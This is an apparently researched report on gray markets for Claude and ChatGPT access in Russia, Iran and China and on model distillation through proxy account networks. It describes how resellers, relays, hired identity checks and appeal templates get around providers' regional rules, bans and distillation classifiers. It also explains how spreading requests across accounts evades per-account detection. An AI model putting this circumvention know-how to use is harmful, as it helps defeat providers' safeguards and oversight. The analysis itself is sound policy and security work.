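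GPTunneL competes with the sole traders and gains if customers think those sellers are risky. Lenta.ru does not explain how the company could know its rivals' sales. GPTunneL's year-end forecast also looks like a simple extrapolation. Vedomosti reports that the taxed segment quadrupled in eight months, or doubled about every four. At that rate it would grow from 700 million rubles in August to 1.4 billion in December, the figure GPTunneL predicts. The company also expects the sole traders' sales to double, to 200–300 million rubles.

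The taxed segment has grown much more in rubles than the sole traders have. If it quadrupled to 700 million rubles a month, it added about 525 million, while the sole traders added at most 150 million. But the sole traders probably grew faster in percentage terms, because they started from almost nothing.

Ivan Kopylov, technical lead at MWS AI, which develops AI products for businesses, gave Vedomosti an estimate of one billion rubles a month, excluding large companies. That is close to GPTunneL's total, but it is unclear whether he reached it independently. Both figures are small compared with the $909 million that Russian companies spent on foreign IT in the second quarter of 2026. Three months of sales at GPTunneL's August level would be about 3% of that.

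### Chinese relays with Russian resellers

A Russian company that buys from a sole trader adds another intermediary, and the relay's operator in China may know only the trader. To find out which Russian company had sent a request, Anthropic would need the trader's records or a clue in the text of the request.

Sole traders in Russia are registered businesses that can issue invoices, which may be one reason companies buy from them. Sole traders can probably also pay a Chinese supplier more easily than their customers could pay an American one.

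A source at a cloud provider told Vedomosti that gray sellers often charge a tenth of the real cost of current models. Chinese relays usually charge 10–30% of the official price, so a trader who resells at 10% needs a supplier that is unusually cheap or misrepresents what it sells. Kopylov said that buyers who pay for Claude often receive cheaper Chinese models such as MiniMax or Qwen.

The cloud source said that intermediaries make their money by storing customers' requests and the answers, then using them to train their own models. Roman Kutsev, the founder of LLM Arena, a service that compares models, confirmed that the risk exists. A sole trader is unlikely to be training a language model, so the accusation is more plausible for his Chinese supplier or for a company that buys the supplier's logs. Nobody has published a test of the Russian sellers, and the cloud provider may be competing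 with them.

If the sole traders really do charge a tenth of the official price, their customers' 100–150 million rubles would buy usage worth 1–1.5 billion rubles at official prices. The taxed aggregators' 700 million would buy less than that even without a markup. The sole traders could therefore be handling more requests than the taxed aggregators, though the comparison fails if many sole traders charge more than a tenth or serve cheaper models.

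Kutsev also said that Russia's shortage of the powerful graphics processors that run large AI models leaves companies dependent on foreign models, even when access is risky and costs several times what foreign providers charge. He presumably meant channels other than the cheap relays. If so, one Russian company could be paying at least 20 times as much as another for access to what both believe is the same model.

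### ChatGPT subscriptions and fake Claude accounts

Private customers mostly buy subscriptions and accounts, and their market has been less stable. www1.ru's *The Game is Over* (2026) reports that Russian sellers offered ready-made ChatGPT accounts, API keys and places in team subscriptions, often for much less than OpenAI charged. Team subscriptions let one paying customer cover several users. In spring 2026, OpenAI's systems began to detect suspicious logins more often. Within weeks, resellers' prices for two types of subscription had risen several-fold, and the bulk resale of accounts had almost stopped.

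This is one of the few reports that a provider's enforcement raised gray-market prices. It comes from Baza, a Russian Telegram news channel, and www1.ru does not give the prices before and after. If it is accurate, sellers of finished accounts may be easier to disrupt than relays. A relay can move a customer's requests to another account without the customer noticing, while a buyer whose account is banned has to go back to the seller.

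Anthropic's bans affected people who seemed willing to pay the full price. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports that a new wave of account closures began on October 1. One user lost his account after paying $200 a month for more than a year and connecting through a server in Finland. The head of e-commerce at Yandex, Russia's largest search company, also published a notice that Anthropic had restricted his access.

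Several hundred accounts were closed in an earlier wave in May, according to Baza. IT workers and entrepreneurs lost conversations and projects that they used for work. A replacement account would have restored their access to the model but not their files.

People in that position are easy targets for fraud. Белый (2026) reports in the Izvestia article *Код вне доступа* that fraudsters have begun selling fake Claude accounts and that Russians are overpaying for accounts that may not work. Honest sellers have trouble too. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) describes intermediaries constantly looking for replacements for accounts that Anthropic has closed. A customer whose new account soon stops working cannot easily tell whether the seller cheated him or Anthropic closed the account.

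### Migrant workers who pass identity checks

Some Russians pay another person to pass Claude's identity check for them. Life.ru, citing Baza, reports that intermediaries recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan at construction sites and other workplaces. The workers pass the check with their own documents for a small payment. All three countries are on Anthropic's list of supported regions.

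The price is uncertain, and the coverage in several outlets adds little to Baza's original report because the story seems to come from that single channel. Life.ru gives 4,000–5,000 rubles, about $46–58. CNews also cites Baza but gives 5,000–10,000 rubles. Antipov (2026), in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается*, an article on the security news site SecurityLab, uses the lower range and notes that the number of customers and the workers' share are unknown.

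The Russian service differs from the reported trade in Indonesia, where a collector gets new accounts verified and then sells them. The Russian customer already has an account and wants to keep it, probably because it contains his work. If the check succeeds, the account is verified with a Tajik construction worker's passport but still holds a Russian programmer's conversations and payment history. Those older records point to the customer, so the account disguises him less well than a bought one would.

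Antipov doubts that the service achieves much. Anthropic's regional restrictions also apply to people in an unsupported region who hold documents from a supported one. A Kyrgyz citizen on a Moscow construction site has no right to use Claude there, so a customer does not gain that right by using his passport. A customer who hands over his login for the check also breaks Anthropic's rule against sharing accounts and remains responsible for anything the intermediary does with it.

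Demand grew after Russians complained in October that they had lost their accounts when they uploaded Russian passports, possibly because a foreign passport looked like the solution. Industry experts told the Russian news organization RBC that Anthropic was also checking users in other countries, and Antipov found no confirmation of a campaign aimed at Russian citizens. Some customers may therefore be paying to hide their nationality when the problem is their location.

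### How the Russian state treats the trade

The Russian authorities appear to tolerate the resale of American AI. GPTunneL gives its estimates to the national press and talks openly about the foreign companies and partners that aggregators use, which it probably would not do if it expected prosecution. Life.ru and Izvestia, which receive funding from the digital development ministry, warned readers that they might waste their money on a Claude account, but Life.ru did not suggest that using Claude was an offense.

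Access can still fail on the Russian side. On September 6, 2026, users in 27 regions began reporting that ChatGPT did not work, according to The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026). The technology site Comss tested connections from five places in Russia and found that they broke off before the request reached OpenAI's servers, while other OpenAI addresses still worked. Comss concluded that the fault was not OpenAI's. BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reports that access returned after several hours. The authorities may have been testing a block, or someone may have made a mistake, so the outage is weak evidence of long-term policy.

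People who promote Russian state interests also use ChatGPT. In February 2026 OpenAI closed accounts that Rybar, a project linked to the Russian military, had used to write posts and comments in Russian, English and Spanish. In August OpenAI reported closing a group of accounts in Russia that promoted an invented research institute. A complete Russian block on ChatGPT would inconvenience such groups as well as ordinary users.

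### In Iran, a connection comes first

An Iranian who wants to use an American model may first have to buy access to the foreign internet. After war with the United States began on February 28, 2026, the Iranian authorities heavily restricted international connections. The restrictions lasted 88 days, according to *آذربایجان با انتقال ترافیک اینترنت ایران در رده‌بندی جهانی مصرف ChatGPT* (2026), from the Iranian technology site Digiato. When connections returned in late May, the monitoring group NetBlocks reported that messaging services and app stores were still restricted.

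VPNs became scarce and expensive. More than two months into the war, a writer for the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw asked a seller for even a limited connection and was refused. He compared the conversation to a drug deal. An engineering student told the German broadcaster DW that she was still buying a VPN on the black market but many of her friends could no longer afford one. Oliver Linow, who works on internet freedom at DW, said that tools for getting past censorship often stop working during a near-total shutdown. At those times, a paid ChatGPT account would have been useless to most people in Iran.

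The government sold some people better access. DW reports that subscribers to the service, Internet Pro, have to identify themselves with their national ID number and a registered mobile number. The student was not sure she would accept it if offered. In Gulf News' *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*, a 34-year-old graphic designer said the service offered too little data for the price, but he bought it because he needed it for work. Inflation was above 50%, and the rial had lost much of its value against the dollar. Someone like him who also wanted a $20 AI subscription would have had to pay for it in dollars, which were getting more expensive by the week.

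Near Iran's border with Iraq, some people bought Iraqi SIM cards instead. IntelliNews' *Iraqi SIM card trade emerges in Iran's western border regions* reports that the cards are cheap compared with other ways around the restrictions. The main buyers are merchants who exchange payment receipts and pictures of goods with Iraqi partners. The Iraqi signal reaches only a short distance into Iran, so the cards don't work in Tehran.

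Many VPNs in Iran belong to institutions or people connected to the government, which also filters the internet, according to the Stimson Center's *Internet filtering in Iran boosts VPN business*. Mohammad-Javad Azari Jahromi, a former communications minister, complained that VPNs were easy to buy and that the authorities could stop the "mafia" behind the trade if they wanted to.

The Stimson Center also reports that US sanctions make it harder for Iranians to buy reputable foreign VPNs, and that experts believe malicious VPNs have infected many Iranian devices. A cybersecurity specialist in Tehran warned that one infected computer at a large internet company could expose the private data of millions of people. Iranian AI users may therefore take a security risk by using a VPN, before they deal with anyone who sells AI accounts.

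### Paying from Iran

Iranian bank cards do not work with the large American AI companies, according to rgb.ir's *Buying an AI account from Iran*, a reference page that sells no accounts and takes no referral fees. The page describes five indirect ways to buy access, each with a drawback besides its price. It treats people who want a monthly subscription separately from developers who want API access because their needs differ.

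rgb.ir does not assess local Iranian intermediaries because it has not tested any. This leaves out the part of the market that would correspond to Taobao shops or Russia's sole traders. The site confirms that indirect ways to pay exist, but not how many people use them or how often a seller takes the money and disappears.

Sanctions can cut Iranians off from a service even when American law may allow companies to provide it. In *The Right to Science Under Siege*, Jafarbeklou (2026) cites General License D-2, which the US Treasury issued to help Iranians get access to the internet, educational platforms and communication tools. She argues that many companies still refuse Iranians out of excessive caution, or over-compliance. The Treasury issued the license in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so it did not write it with chatbots in mind. The license also permits transactions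 but does not require companies to offer services or banks to process payments.

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that works on internet access, found that sanctions made some sites completely inaccessible from Iran, even when users tried to get past the government's filters. It says that the lack of modern cloud services severely limits Iranian developers' ability to compete abroad. A developer who needs an American model for a product faces a harder problem than a student who wants help with an essay, because the student may manage with occasional access but the product needs a connection and a payment method that work every day.

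### When the government gets around the block

Until October 2026, Iran's communications ministry got around OpenAI's restriction on the country at the level of network infrastructure, and people there could use ChatGPT freely, according to the semi-official Fars news agency, whose report appears in Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026). The ministry's methods then appeared to stop working, and the app began telling users in Iran that OpenAI did not support their country.

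Fars is close to the authorities and had reason to give the ministry credit, but its account has some support. In June, Digiato reported that Azerbaijan had jumped to third place in a world ranking of ChatGPT use because Iranian traffic was passing through the country. This routing may have been the ministry's arrangement, although neither report links the two.

Such rerouting also makes national statistics unreliable. Modern.az's *Artificial intelligence ranking announced* reports that Azerbaijan ranked 62nd in overall use of generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Microsoft AI Economy Institute. The two rankings measure different things, but the difference between 62nd and third would be hard to explain by Azerbaijani demand alone. Statistics based on the location of network addresses could have counted users in Iran as Azerbaijani.

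The ministry's help may also have reduced demand for bought accounts. People who only wanted the free version of ChatGPT didn't need a foreign card or a bought account if the app worked normally. The October change would have sent these users back to VPNs, but it is too recent for anyone to have documented its effect on account sales.

Behzad Akbari, an Iranian deputy communications minister, said that US sanctions had closed about 30% of major internet sites and services to Iranians, including AI models, cloud services and programming tools. His figure does not cover the sites that Iran's own government blocks, which include Facebook, Instagram, Telegram and YouTube. It also does not distinguish what American law prohibits from what companies choose to withhold.

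There is much more evidence about internet access in Iran than about the sale of AI access there. There is no reliable estimate of the number of account sellers, their prices or the share of accounts that work, and no published audit of models resold in Iran. Iranians have experience buying access informally through the VPN trade, but that does not establish that a comparable market in Claude or ChatGPT has developed.

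### China, Russia and Iran compared

A country's rate of AI use is a poor guide to the size of its gray market. According to Microsoft's first-quarter figures, 12.6% of working-age people in Iran and 9.5% in Russia used generative AI. The rate was 9% in Ukraine, where the American companies offer their services, so the restrictions alone cannot explain Russia's low rate. Russia's figure may also leave out VPN users.

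Many people also have a free alternative in DeepSeek's chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* found that DeepSeek adoption was strongest in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Users there who only ask everyday questions may have no reason to buy from the gray market. Gray-market customers are more likely to be people who need a particular American model, especially for programming, or who distrust Chinese models.

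| | China | Russia | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle | Providers' regional bans and identity checks; high official prices | Payment; providers' regional bans | A working connection, then payment |
| Main product | Discounted API access through relays | API access billed in rubles; personal accounts | VPNs; little evidence on AI accounts |
| Typical seller | Relay operators and Taobao shops | Taxed aggregators, about 50 sole traders and Telegram sellers | VPN sellers; AI sellers hardly documented |
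| Government's attitude | Mostly tolerant, but concerned about data leaving the country | Aggregators operate openly; one brief ChatGPT outage of unclear origin | Filters and shuts down the internet, but reportedly helped people reach ChatGPT |
| Quality of evidence | Fairly good on methods and some relays; poor on total size | One interested company's estimates and reports from a Telegram channel | Fairly good on connections; very thin on AI sales |

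## Copying models through networks of accounts

A student in Wuhan who wants help with her code and a company that wants to train a rival to Claude can buy access from the same relay. Distillation requires many varied requests to the stronger model and a record of its answers. A relay can send the requests through its pool of accounts and log the answers on its server, so it can serve the company without changing how it operates.

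The two customers also help each other without knowing it. The student's questions make the company's traffic harder to pick out, and the company's bulk orders help pay for the accounts she uses. If the operator sells his logs, her conversations may become training data too.

Distillation is a normal technique. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research center at Georgetown University, told American senators in April 2026 that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics often distill commercial models for research (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The American companies object when someone uses their models to train a competitor, which their terms forbid.

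### The accusations of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it calls fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 (about 1%) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic says that data attached to the requests led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. Other companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

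None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed covered the accusations. In the same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill American models, according to Defense One (2026).

### How busy the accounts were

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic did not say when the campaigns began, so this could mean 22 exchanges a day for a month or fewer than four a day for half a year. Either rate would be plausible for a programmer. A coding tool may contact the model each time it reads a file, changes a line or runs a test, so an afternoon's work can take a hundred exchanges or more, and a busy developer could probably reach 670 within a week or two.

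The number of exchanges per account varied widely around this average. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each. The accounts may also have handled more requests than these figures suggest. One network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, which the 16 million total presumably excludes.

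Later accusations included dates, so daily rates can be calculated. On June 10, Anthropic wrote to two senior senators about Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with Claude. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the figures from that letter. The other rows come from the misuse report Anthropic published in September, in which it accused seven Chinese companies.

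| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba | Its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
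| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

At 860 exchanges a day, an account sends one every 100 seconds around the clock. One enthusiast running several AI agents might do that, but 3,500 people are unlikely to do it on the same day. Moonshot's accounts, by contrast, were less active than many programmers' accounts would be. They carried questions that Moonshot secretly passed on from its own customers, so their requests would also have been as varied as real people's questions.

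Volume per account is therefore a poor test, and in February Anthropic relied more on repetition. One of its examples was a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless when one person sends it. Variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. If 200 accounts split 20,000 of them evenly, each would send only 100, and a provider checking accounts one at a time would probably notice nothing. Looking for repetition across accounts works on a company that writes its own prompts in bulk, but it would work much less well on traffic like Moonshot's.

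The Alibaba figures also rose sharply over the summer. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At most 28.8 million of them can have occurred by June 5, so at least 122 million would have come in the next eight weeks, or over two million a day. Either Alibaba sped up around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed or had not yet linked to Alibaba.

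### The response in Washington

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he wrote that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection. The memo attributes the charge to government information and does not name any company.

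According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memo commits the administration to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. The administration will also "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memo imposes no penalty. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

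The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies that extract abilities from American models, along with the "fraudulent account network providers" that help them. It would create a public list of offenders and allow, but not require, the president to sanction them. A relay could therefore face sanctions even if it never trained a model.

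Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that administration officials in July accused Moonshot of copying Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that steal technology this way. Researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

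Anthropic's September report offers little support for the charge about Fable. It accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, but says most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to the older Opus models. The attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Moonshot may have reached Fable in ways that Anthropic did not detect or chose not to publish.

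OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that by September 30 the company was alleging wide-scale distillation by Moonshot.

### How much copying helps

Officials and researchers disagree about how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) take the strongest position. In their joint advisory of September 8, they describe distillation as "the core" of six Chinese companies' strategies for developing AI, and say Beijing is probably aware of it. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list, which includes Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun.

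Toner had reached a different judgment in April. She saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. The companies also have capable researchers and could acquire secrets through hacking or from insiders. Querying a model gives a company training data rather than a full copy of the model, and the company still has to combine that data with everything else that goes into building one.

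The exchanges contain little text compared with the several trillion words that leading models train on. If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February accusation ran to 1,000 words, they would total 16 billion words, less than 1% of even a two-trillion-word collection. But good worked examples matter far more than their share of the words suggests in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and write software. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it has not published those experiments. Toner expressed her doubts about the size of the benefit before the accusations against Alibaba, which involved about nine times as many exchanges, so her doubts apply better to the February campaigns than to the later ones.

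### Who runs the networks

Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House both misread the proxy networks as something a few laboratories designed for copying models. In her view, those laboratories draw on a much larger retail market of students, professors and programmers. Logs from that market may also reach buyers other than the well-known laboratories, so acting against a handful of companies would leave most of the trade in place.

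Her criticism applies more to the memo, at least as officials and journalists have quoted it, than to Anthropic. In February Anthropic had already said that the laboratories bought access from commercial resellers, one of which also served unrelated customers. By September it was also accusing resellers of selling users' conversations to AI companies, much as Qian had suspected.

The laboratories' share of the traffic is still in dispute, as is who directs the networks. Several of Anthropic's clues do not settle either question. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated rhythm, but the accounts of any relay would do the same, since one operator pays for them and software divides the work among them. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Programmers also rush to try new models, so a sudden switch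 is weak evidence unless the requests are repetitive.

The mix of traffic in each pool would be better evidence. If the laboratories sent 90% of the requests through the network of 20,000 accounts, somebody probably built it for them. If they sent 5%, it was a retail business with a few large customers. Anthropic could estimate the split from its own records, but it has published only the laboratories' part of the traffic.

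It would also help to know who registered and paid for the accounts. The cases that Anthropic describes suggest that some laboratories may run their own networks while others buy access from independent suppliers. MiniMax allegedly set up its own relay behind a shell company. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Alibaba would have little reason to run accounts for its competitors, so an independent supplier probably sold access to all three.

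Purchased logs are the hardest part to measure. A company can buy other people's conversations with Claude without sending any requests itself, so Anthropic sees only the original customers. Its methods detect companies that query Claude directly but can miss those that buy logs, so its counts could understate the market Qian describes. According to Anthropic, SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed its purchased transcripts, which is probably how Anthropic learned of the purchases. In most cases, proof would have to come from a seller's records or from a customer's conversation turning up in a laboratory's training data.

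### Who gains from each account

Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to emphasize campaigns by Chinese laboratories. The laboratories are its competitors, and Axios reports that American companies are increasingly choosing cheaper Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi. Anthropic also supports export controls on advanced chips. It argues that people wrongly take China's progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of it depends on abilities copied from American models. That argument is stronger the more the laboratories rely on distillation.

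The White House's accusation could serve as leverage in trade talks. Kratsios issued his memo three weeks before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. American AI companies are also in an awkward position to defend intellectual property, because artists, authors and media companies are suing them, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports.

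Their critics have interests too. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, the state-owned Global Times asked Tian Feng for comment, and he accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later of buying transcripts. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper.

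These interests are a reason to want evidence from someone other than the accusers and the accused. Just Security notes that the public debate has relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted, and sees the assessment in the House bill as a way to create a more independent record. American investigators would still depend heavily on the AI companies' data. China's internet regulator, which is investigating some of the accused companies, is better placed to learn what they bought and from whom, but it has little reason to publish evidence that would support American sanctions.

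## Bans, false alarms and revenue from rule-breakers

Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day. The roughly 24,000 accounts that it linked to Chinese laboratories in its February accusation would be 0.2% of that total. Over the same six months, banned users filed 398,000 appeals and the company reversed 42,000 bans.

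Anthropic publishes more figures on account bans than its rivals, so most of what outsiders know about enforcement concerns Claude. But its page does not break down the bans by country or reason. The total combines accounts closed for breaking Anthropic's usage policy, terms of service or regional rules, so it would include a spammer, a 15-year-old and a programmer in Shenzhen.

### What the ban count measures

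Earlier editions of the page give the figures for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and the appeal figures for late 2025 (Anthropic). *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article on a site for programmers, also gives the ban count for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
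| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in half a year. Part of the increase must come from growth, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Sellers may also have registered more accounts in bulk, or Anthropic may have become better at spotting them. In August 2025 the page mentioned only violations of the usage policy, and the next edition added the terms of service and the regional rules. If Anthropic began counting regional bans then, that could explain some of the rise to 1.45 million, but not the later jump to 11.4 million, because the wording did not change again.

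A company can ban many accounts and still fail to stop gray-market access. If Anthropic closed every relay's accounts each morning and the relays had new ones by evening, it would report a huge number of bans, but the relays' customers would hardly notice.

The count also doesn't measure how many people lost access. According to Huxiu's history of account bans, a member of a Chinese programmers' forum lost a Claude account in January 2025 that he had paid for and used for over a year. He appealed and opened a second account, but Anthropic closed it within a minute of his subscribing and refunded him. His appeal then succeeded, Anthropic apologized, and he went back to the first account. He probably added two bans, one appeal and one reversal to the statistics, though he ended up losing nothing.

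One decision can also produce many bans. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an April 2026 post by alpinisme on the programmers' forum Hacker News, describes how about 70 people at an agricultural technology company received emails suspending their accounts. Each email offered an individual appeal, so alpinisme first tried to work out what he or she had done. Anthropic had not warned the company's account administrators either. Conversely, a ban on a relay's account counts as one ban but may cut off a dozen unrelated users.

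### Why 10.6% is not an error rate

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans and received 398,000 appeals, a ratio of 10.6%. This ratio is not the error rate for all bans, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal and the people who appeal are not typical. A customer who believes they did nothing wrong and has two years of work in the account has far more reason to appeal than someone who owns a thousand automated accounts and loses one.

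If every wrongly banned person had appealed and won, the error rate would be 42,000 out of 11.4 million, or 0.37%. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly closed about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million, though that is not certain.

Some of the 42,000 successful appellants may have broken the rules. Since at least August 2024, Chinese users have been exchanging templates for appeal letters that include an invented explanation for suspicious log-ins, and one user reported that his letter had worked. The figure also leaves out innocent people who gave up on an appeal or never filed one. Huxiu mentions users who waited months for a reply, and appeals still undecided at the end of June would count as appeals but not as reversals.

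Banned users also have less reason to appeal if they only want their files. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, someone banned for violating the usage policy can still log in to export their data. The page doesn't explicitly mention the same option for people banned for their location.

The change in the success rate is more informative than its level. About 4.2% of appeals succeeded in late 2024 and 3.3% in late 2025, and the 2026 rate is roughly three times the late-2025 rate. Reviewers may have become more generous, or Anthropic may have made more mistakes per ban as it closed accounts faster. The number of appeals gives some support to the second explanation. Few bans on bots lead to appeals, so if the additional ten million bans had fallen almost entirely on bots, appeals per hundred bans should have dropped sharply. Instead, they stayed at about 3.5. Either many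 of the newly banned were real people, or the operators of bulk accounts had begun to appeal in bulk as well.

### A detector that errs once in a thousand requests

Anthropic has published an error rate for one of its detectors, which targets distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) describes several new measures, which chiefly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers.

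That reasoning makes better training material than the answers alone. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. A copier who gets only summaries loses 8.6 points. How much he still gains from them depends on what his model could do before training.

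The detector is a pair of classifiers, programs that sort requests into suspicious and ordinary ones. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%, which usually means that they wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Most flagged requests could still be legitimate if rule-breaking ones are rare enough.

Anthropic does not publish how many requests it receives, so this example is illustrative. Suppose Claude gets 100 million requests a day, and the classifiers flag exactly 0.1% of innocent requests and 90% of those sent by distillers.

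| Distillers' requests that day | Correctly flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Innocent share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | About 100,000 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | About 100,000 | 53% |
| 3 million | 2.7 million | About 97,000 | 3% |

The bottom row resembles the busiest day of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, when there were nearly three million exchanges. Almost every flag would be right on such a day, but on a quiet day the same classifiers would mostly flag innocent people. A tenfold lower false-positive rate would cut false flags to about 10,000 a day, but the share of flags that were wrong would still depend on how much abuse there was that day.

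A busy programmer's coding tool might send 670 requests in a week or two. That programmer would have about a 49% chance of at least one wrong flag if the error rate were 0.1%, and about 6% if it were 0.01%. One flag does little harm, since it blocks a single request, but Anthropic imposes tighter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and may close them. If it acted only after five flags, and errors were random, about one such programmer in 1,500 would reach the threshold by accident at the 0.1% rate. Errors probably aren't random, though, because a researcher whose honest work looks like extraction will set off the classifiers repeatedly, and will look more guilty each time.

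Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, to make repeated attempts expensive. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that legitimate customers can also be charged for blocked requests. The sums are small for most people, but Anthropic does earn a little money from requests it blocks by mistake.

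Anthropic estimates, from what it calls early evidence, that its measures have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by a factor of 10 to 100, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The company can count only the extraction it recognizes, so the figures would overstate the reduction if distillers used an unfamiliar method or bought logs from a relay. The measures also do little about the ordinary gray market, because a student in Wuhan who wants her program to work needs Claude's answer but can do without a transcript of its reasoning.

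Alongside the new safeguards, Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after the activity began. If a relay shares its accounts with a laboratory, its ordinary customers lose those accounts too, so the speed of the bans matters more to them than the number.

### The October closures in Hong Kong

In early October 2026, people in Hong Kong and Russia reported losing access to Claude despite using VPNs, according to the Russian business site RB.RU. Jin (2026), in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN*, noted on October 3 that Anthropic had announced no change of policy.

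Hong Kong is not on Anthropic's list of supported regions, and RB.RU suggests that the company may have begun to enforce the list more strictly. The closures in Hong Kong began within the same few days as those in Russia, so Anthropic more likely tightened its detection everywhere than targeted Hong Kong. The evidence comes mainly from users' complaints, which don't show how many accounts the company closed.

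Jin's headline blames VPN use itself. If Anthropic did treat a VPN as grounds for suspicion, it would also have caught customers in supported countries who use one for work or privacy. In June a user called Amir6 reported a similar experience in *None-US Claude users*. After more than two years on paid plans, usually the most expensive available, the user received a notice that "suspicious signals" pointed to a possible breach of the supported-country policy. Anthropic refunded the subscription and the unused credits. The user gave the local time as Eastern, the zone of New York and Toronto, and blamed the ban on having tried Fable, which Anthropic had withdrawn worldwide days earlier because of American export controls. Only Anthropic can confirm that guess.

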